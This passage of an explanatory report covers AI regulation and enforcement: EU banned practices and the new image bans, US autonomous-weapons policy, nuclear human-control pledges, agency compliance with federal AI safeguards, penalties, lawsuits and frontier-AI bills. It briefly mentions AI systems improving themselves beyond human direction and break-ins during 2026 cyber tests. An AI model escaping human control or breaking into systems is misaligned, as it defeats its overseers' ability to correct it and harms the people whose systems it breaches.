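| Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions they would not otherwise make | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
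| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same |
| Scoring people by their behaviour or personality over time | Applies only if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Does not cover help with a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime |
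| Building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV | Does not cover targeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or similar traits | Some labelling of lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people remotely in public, in real time, for law enforcement | Certain searches for victims or missing people, imminent threats to life or of terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
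| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people | Explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Legal defences, such as police investigations |

The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the original eight banned practices as unacceptable because of their potential risks to European values and fundamental rights. But few of these bans are absolute. For example, police may scan a crowd for a kidnapped child, normally with prior permission from a judge or an independent authority, which makes the rule closer to permission with strict safeguards than to a prohibition.

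The banned use of AI to predict crime closely resembles a use on the high-risk list. Police software that scores residents by age, debts and address to predict who is likely to commit burglaries is illegal because it relies on profiling alone. If detectives have already found a man's fingerprints on a broken window, they may use software to help assess his involvement, but the high-risk rules apply.

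It is less clear whether the ban applies if the software adds an old theft conviction to each resident's profile. The provider could argue that the assessment is no longer based "solely" on profiling, which would make it high-risk instead of banned. An opponent could reply that the conviction proves an earlier theft but has no direct link to any new burglary. The opponent's reading seems better, because otherwise a provider could escape the ban by adding one token fact. But the wording is open to dispute, and a court may have to settle it.

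According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ban on inferring emotions covers only inferences from biometric data and does not count pain or tiredness as emotions. A camera that detects a lorry driver falling asleep is therefore outside the ban. The ban stops a call centre from inferring anger from an employee's voice but not from typed messages, though the employee may find both equally intrusive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the ban may still be illegal under data-protection law.

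### The 2026 bans on sexual images

The two newest bans target "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council describe non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence that can do lasting psychological harm, and argue that AI makes such abuse possible on a large scale.

The ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person. It doesn't cover cartoons, nudes that depict no identifiable person, or a tool that shows how clothes would fit without exposing anyone. Consent must be explicit and specific to the generated image, so a person who posted a nude photograph has not agreed to an AI version. Consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material. Police may still handle such material in an investigation, and testers may still check whether a system complies with the ban.

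A provider breaks the law if it sells a system for either purpose. It also breaks the law if its general image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. Such steps include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse.

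For general image generators, then, the ban works much like a duty to have safeguards. The European Parliament and Council require measures that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. They give no figure for "sufficiently". Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, one in 10,000 seeks a banned image, and the filters miss 1% of those:

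10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10 banned images a day

A provider could call a filter excellent because it stops 99% of attempts, even if the service still produced about 3,650 such images a year. An authority would have to decide whether the filter is good enough.

The ban on use applies only to a deployer that sets out to make the material. A marketing agency that uses a poorly protected generator to design a poster does not break the ban. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI privately, so the case against a teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate at home depends on criminal law. The app's provider can still be liable under the Act.

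The law firm Cooley says existing apps, unlike high-risk systems, get no grace period. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

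The digital-rights network EDRi accepts that the harm is real, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that lawmakers rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's own review process. It also complains that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The complaint about exports seems more serious. Waiting for a review would have left victims without the ban for longer, but it is hard to see why a European company should be free to sell an app abroad when the EU considers it unacceptable at home.

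### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. In the US, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of these weapons as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

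The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. If a change takes a weapon outside what the officials reviewed, it needs new approvals. If the army adapted a drone approved for attacking tanks in open desert to attack trucks in a city, the drone would probably need both approvals again.

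Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 900 metres a second arrives in 28 seconds, which leaves little time to seek approval for each shot.

These procedures can make autonomous weapons easier to build. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", though it might sound like more regulation. The department has revealed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are.

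On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports a 90-day deadline, which ended on 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The requirements described here come from the 2023 text, and a revision may differ. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the defence secretary that a hasty update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

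Congress has considered setting firmer rules itself. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

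AI companies have tried to set their own limits. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the US. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The dispute shows that a company's limits can be hard to maintain when its customer is a government, which can apply pressure or switch to a less restrictive supplier.

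No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, though countries have discussed them under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Many favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulating all others. But the talks work by consensus, so one country can block a result. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 countries abstaining. The convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026 on elements of a possible agreement, which might or might not be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

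### Nuclear weapons and the US-China talks

Governments have come closest to agreeing on a limit for AI in decisions about using nuclear weapons. In 2022, the US, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" these decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment.

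An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president might have only minutes to decide. The word "informing" matters because, if the only evidence is an AI system's warning, the president is in much the same position as a recruiter who sees a score but no CV. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

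Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. In December, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's November report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, that agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so it is best to treat the claim as one official's account of a conversation. Without a text, neither country can show what the other promised, or whether "involved" means approving an attack or only monitoring it.

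### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that he warned AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

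The G20 includes the US, China and Russia, so their agreement would matter politically, but G20 declarations are not legally binding. Britain also has no dedicated AI law to serve as a model. Business Quarter's December article, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come first, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill.

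The compact would also have to define control. If control means that people can always stop a system and undo its changes, governments could test for it. Requiring approval of every step would not be a sensible definition, since coding agents already take thousands of actions without asking anyone.

### Are absolute limits justified?

Defenders of firm limits argue that someone must be answerable for a decision to kill. If a commander, a programmer and a manufacturer each control only part of an attack, each can blame the others. Requiring a named officer to decide makes responsibility clearer, but it is unfair to that officer if the machine leaves them no real choice.

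Defenders also fear that automated systems could escalate a conflict before anyone intervenes. In a harmless example from 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove a biology textbook above $23 million on Amazon. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's and the other at 1.2706 times, so each full round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and ten rounds raised it more than tenfold. Each rule looked reasonable on its own. Two armed forces whose systems each respond slightly more strongly than the other could create a similar spiral, with far less time to correct it. Requiring a person to approve each escalation slows the spiral, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine.

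Critics reply that "human control" can describe very different arrangements. For a gun that defends a ship, it could mean any of these:

| Meaning of control | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | The missile may arrive first |
| A person watches and can stop the gun | The warning may come too late |
| A person sets the area, time and permitted targets | An airliner may enter the area unexpectedly |
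| A person answers for the result | This alone does not prevent a mistake |

The term "autonomous weapon" has no agreed meaning, which Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes as a critical gap. A country could therefore support a ban and define its own weapons as something else.

Critics also warn that a ban could rule out machines that make fewer mistakes than people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A system that acted only on its own data might have held fire. But in 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three people, even though operators were supervising the batteries. Neither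 case shows which arrangement is safer overall.

Banning an AI function or reserving it for people is easier to justify when people lose little by it. A ban on nudification apps takes away almost nothing of value, because the apps are made to do harm. Reserving nuclear launches for people also sacrifices little in ordinary times, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want automatic retaliation as a deterrent, but a false alarm could then start the war that the deterrent was meant to prevent. Requiring a person to approve each shot a ship fires at an incoming missile is much harder to justify, because the delay could kill the crew. Limiting where, when and at what the ship's gun may fire would probably protect more people than requiring approval for each shot.

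## Who enforces the rules, and are they followed?

Authorities cannot yet use most of the penalties that lawmakers have created for high-risk AI, so the best evidence on compliance comes from US federal agencies. These agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Some applied the practices or withdrew their tools. Others relabelled a tool so that the requirement no longer applied, and several departments published nothing.

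### The deadline of 3 April 2026

The White House budget office, OMB, set the AI risk management deadline for federal agencies a year in advance in memorandum M-25-21. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and looked at their public inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | Result in April |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others |
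| Labor | Said that its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details, complied |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one of three high-impact uses and listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
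| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update |

Veterans Affairs had the most work to do to comply. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the department had labelled 215 of its 367 AI uses high-impact. That is nearly half of the 445 high-impact uses that GovExec (2026) counted across the government. However, only about 94 of the 215 were in use, and the practices do not apply to tools still in development. The deadline worked as intended if the department withdrew the four tools because it could not complete their safeguards.

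A completed field in an AI inventory shows only that someone answered the question. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) describes Homeland Security's entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. The department reported "sufficient monitoring protocols" for harm to privacy and civil rights, but gave no results or error rate. The immigration agency that uses the app also said it does not test or evaluate the matching models.

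Agencies need staff as well as paperwork to apply safeguards. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said in October that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency in that position could list a human reviewer in its compliance file even though nobody has time to do the reviews.

### When a new label removes a duty

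The Energy Department's relabelling of Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory looks reasonable. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an office assistant, and a physicist who uses it to shorten an email isn't basing a significant decision on it. The original label was probably an error, and keeping it would have taken testers away from riskier tools. The department was less consistent at Los Alamos, where it waived the independent review for a document search tool that didn't need a waiver because the department had labelled it not high-impact.

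Veterans Affairs made the opposite error with a similar product. Its clinicians used Copilot Chat and another chatbot, VA GPT, to draft medical notes and summarise patients' care, but the department labelled neither one high-impact. It did give that label to a tool that listens to appointments and writes up the notes. The inspector general's audit, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), found that the chatbots and this tool had similar functions. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared on an internal site, 79 were clinical. The department's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, and FedScoop reports that they put rapid access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical". A single label for every use of Copilot would be wrong for some uses, because the same assistant can write a lunch invitation or a medical record.

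Health and Human Services labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact,'* the department had put four uses under extra safeguards in 2024, but listed none of them as high-impact in 2025.

One of the four dealt with reports that a child released from government care might be in danger. In 2024 the department planned for the tool to recommend which reports staff should handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete. If the department dropped the ranking, the risk fell and the new label may be right. If only the description changed, a software error could still cause staff to handle an urgent report last.

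The same department plans to have AI make a "first cut at scoring" scholarship essays. It did not list this tool as presumed high-impact, although the tool resembles the CV scorer and could affect who can afford to train as a nurse.

Across the government, agencies rebutted the presumption that a use was high-impact in 110 cases, about one for every four uses that they labelled high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that many agencies argued that the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover a program that only looks up an address, so it would need an exemption like the EU's for preparatory tasks.

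The federal personnel office thinks agencies have applied the "high-impact" label too widely. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact by default (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards.

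Starr and Anex-Ries can both be right about different tools, so the number of relabelled uses is hard to interpret without the reasons. An agency should have to publish the old label, the new one, and what it changed in the system or its use. An auditor can check a specific change, such as the removal of a ranking in March, but a statement that the output is "not a principal basis" mostly repeats the legal test.

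### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security posted its update in late July, nearly four months after the deadline. The department had more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, and any deployed use without the safeguards should have stopped in April. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the new entries with those from January.

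| Tool | Change | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller identity app | No longer high-impact; earlier safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Visa-applicant database with face recognition | No longer high-impact | It works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Licence-plate reader | Returned to pilot status; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Airport "Answer Engine" | Now high-impact; safeguard answers added | None |

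The licence-plate reader had been in operation since September 2025. Only limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so the department should have explained why it treated a system that had been operating for ten months as a trial. The deleted answers had only read "in-progress", but they at least showed the public that the work was unfinished.

The department also retired some tools. One, Hurricane Score, had rated immigrants from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to disappear while their cases were pending. Another had screened job applicants' CVs since January. The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions, so it is unclear whether it retired them because of the safeguards, poor results or something else.

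A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September could make exceptions easier. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so it cannot lawfully cancel OMB's minimum practices. But Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that the directive does not require waivers to have independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

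### What outside auditors found

The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. In September its inspector general described a pilot, missing from that inventory, to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact and that managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses.

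Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had already found that the agency published its first inventory only in March 2026. Officials could not determine why it had not published one earlier, and cited missing documentation and staff turnover (GAO, 2026).

Auditors can reach different conclusions because they check different things, and checking whether the listed entries are complete does not reveal uses missing from the inventory. GAO found in February that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department had failed to meet even the government's minimal transparency standards. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general had found 66 uses that the department left out of public reporting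 without a formal justification.

Inspectors general can investigate and embarrass an agency, but they generally cannot order it to stop using a tool. Veterans Affairs fully accepted two of its inspector general's three recommendations, including an evaluation of whether the chatbots are high-impact, and accepted the third in principle. A correction is therefore likely, but the department's acceptance came eight months after the review began, and clinicians could use the chatbots throughout that time.

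### Which penalties can authorities use now?

Companies, unlike federal agencies, can face fines. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems. They can demand documents and data, order a provider to correct a system, or take the system off the market. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It can request information and evaluate a model, and the Commission can fine the provider or restrict the model's sale.

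The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Enforcer and rules | Maximum penalty | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| EU national authorities, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
| EU national authorities, high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No; from December 2027 for listed uses |
| European Commission, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, since August 2026 |
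| South Korea's science ministry, AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | No; a grace period runs until at least January 2027 |
| Colorado's attorney general, 2026 law | $20,000 per violation | No; from January 2027 |
| California's attorney general, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Yes |

For large companies, the EU limit is the higher of the two figures, so a company with worldwide turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for breaching a high-risk duty. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure.

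South Korea's fine is small, and not every breach leads directly to one. If a company has no risk management plan, for example, the ministry can order it to make one, then fine the company if it ignores the order. The order and the bad publicity will probably worry a large company more than the fine.

Colorado's limit per violation is similarly small, but the total can be large because its consumer-protection law counts a separate violation for each consumer affected. An employer that failed to tell 5,000 applicants about its CV tool could in theory owe $100 million. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but the possibility gives the attorney general a strong position in settlement talks.

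A large fine deters a company only if someone is likely to detect the breach. Suppose a provider would save €1 million by skipping the tests on its CV tool, and the fine would be €15 million:

Chance of a fine × €15 million > €1 million

Chance of a fine > 6.7%

Below that probability, breaking the rule is cheaper on average, at least if the provider ignores its reputation and possible lawsuits. With a fine of $20,000, it would be cheaper even if the authority caught the provider every time.

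### Cases under older laws

Discrimination, consumer and privacy laws already apply to AI, whatever risk label a company chooses.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model considered the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that a separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. It also accused Earnest of failing to test its models for unfair results. The settlement requires the company to set up written controls for its models, test the models for discrimination and report to the attorney general. These requirements resemble the duties the EU has postponed until December 2027, but they bind only one lender. Because the case settled,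 no court ruled on the allegations.

In May 2025, Italy's data-protection authority announced a €5 million fine for Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had not checked users' ages, although the company said that minors could not use the service. The authority also ordered Luka to comply with data-protection law. Companion chatbots are not on the EU's high-risk list, but this case shows that data-protection law can still address some of their risks. The authority did not decide whether conversations with the chatbot harm lonely users.

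The best-known hiring case, Mobley v. Workday, is still unresolved. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no recruiter read the application.

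Workday argued that employers, not their software supplier, make hiring decisions. In 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age-discrimination claim. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, so the group could be enormous.

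In June 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights law did not apply to claims in a lawsuit over hiring bias in its AI software. The judge called this position "odd" because it might instead expose the company to the laws of all 50 states (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). She then refused to dismiss the disputed claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), which include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

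That ruling lets the claims proceed without deciding whether they are true. At this stage a judge asks whether the alleged facts would break the law if the plaintiff proved them. As of 1 July 2026, when *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (Hill, 2026) was published, the court had neither found that the software discriminated nor ordered Workday to add safeguards. If Mobley wins, US suppliers of hiring tools would have a strong reason to run the kind of group tests that the EU will require, since they could no longer count on their customers to take all the blame.

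### Proposals for frontier AI

Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
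| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval needed before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; developer liability for a model's unintended actions against others; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards solving the problem of self-classification, because its evaluators would not have to rely on what a developer chose to publish. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. Approval before release is simpler to enforce but would come too late for dangers that arise during development or testing, such as the break-ins during cyber tests in 2026.

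On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

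The nonprofits face at least two difficulties in pursuing these claims. First, California generally lets a private party sue under its unfair-competition law only if that party has lost money or property. The state's supreme court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice, and that ruling may help the nonprofits. Second, they would have to persuade a judge to define "most advanced" and to halt an industry over a catastrophe that has not happened. The companies' own warnings are evidence that the danger is serious, but they do not by themselves prove that building the models is an unfair business practice.

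### How violations come to light

Incident reports work best for sudden harm that somebody notices, such as a wrong dose in a hospital. But the people filing them have to know that AI was involved. The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General found that the department could not trace which medical notes a chatbot had helped write, so staff might report a wrong dose without anyone connecting it to the chatbot. The department has since begun developing a way to report AI-related events.

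Audits can find harm that nobody has experienced as an incident, such as a CV-screening tool missing a larger share of suitable women than of suitable men. Auditors can also find tools missing from an inventory, as at the Small Business Administration. But they can examine only the period and records they have access to, so a provider could pass an audit in May and release a worse version of its tool in June.

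A whistleblower may know what a company left out of the records. For example, an engineer might reveal that the provider ran a fairness test five times and filed only the result that passed, which an auditor who receives one test report is unlikely to discover. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and the AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But a whistleblower may know only one part of a project and can misjudge what colleagues have already fixed.

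Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents, because US courts can compel companies to hand them over, and they are the only one of these routes that regularly pays victims. An individual can sometimes produce the first evidence. One applicant to the tutoring company iTutorGroup applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only as the younger person. The company's software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled the case for $365,000 in 2023. Such a simple test would probably not expose a tool that weighs hundreds of factors.

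Liability claims are slow and don't cover every harm. Litigation over Workday's software, for example, has taken more than three years. EU countries must apply a new product liability directive, which expressly covers software, to products sold after 9 December 2026. A worker injured by a robot with a defective AI camera will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, so an applicant wrongly rejected by a CV tool will still have to rely on equality or data-protection law.
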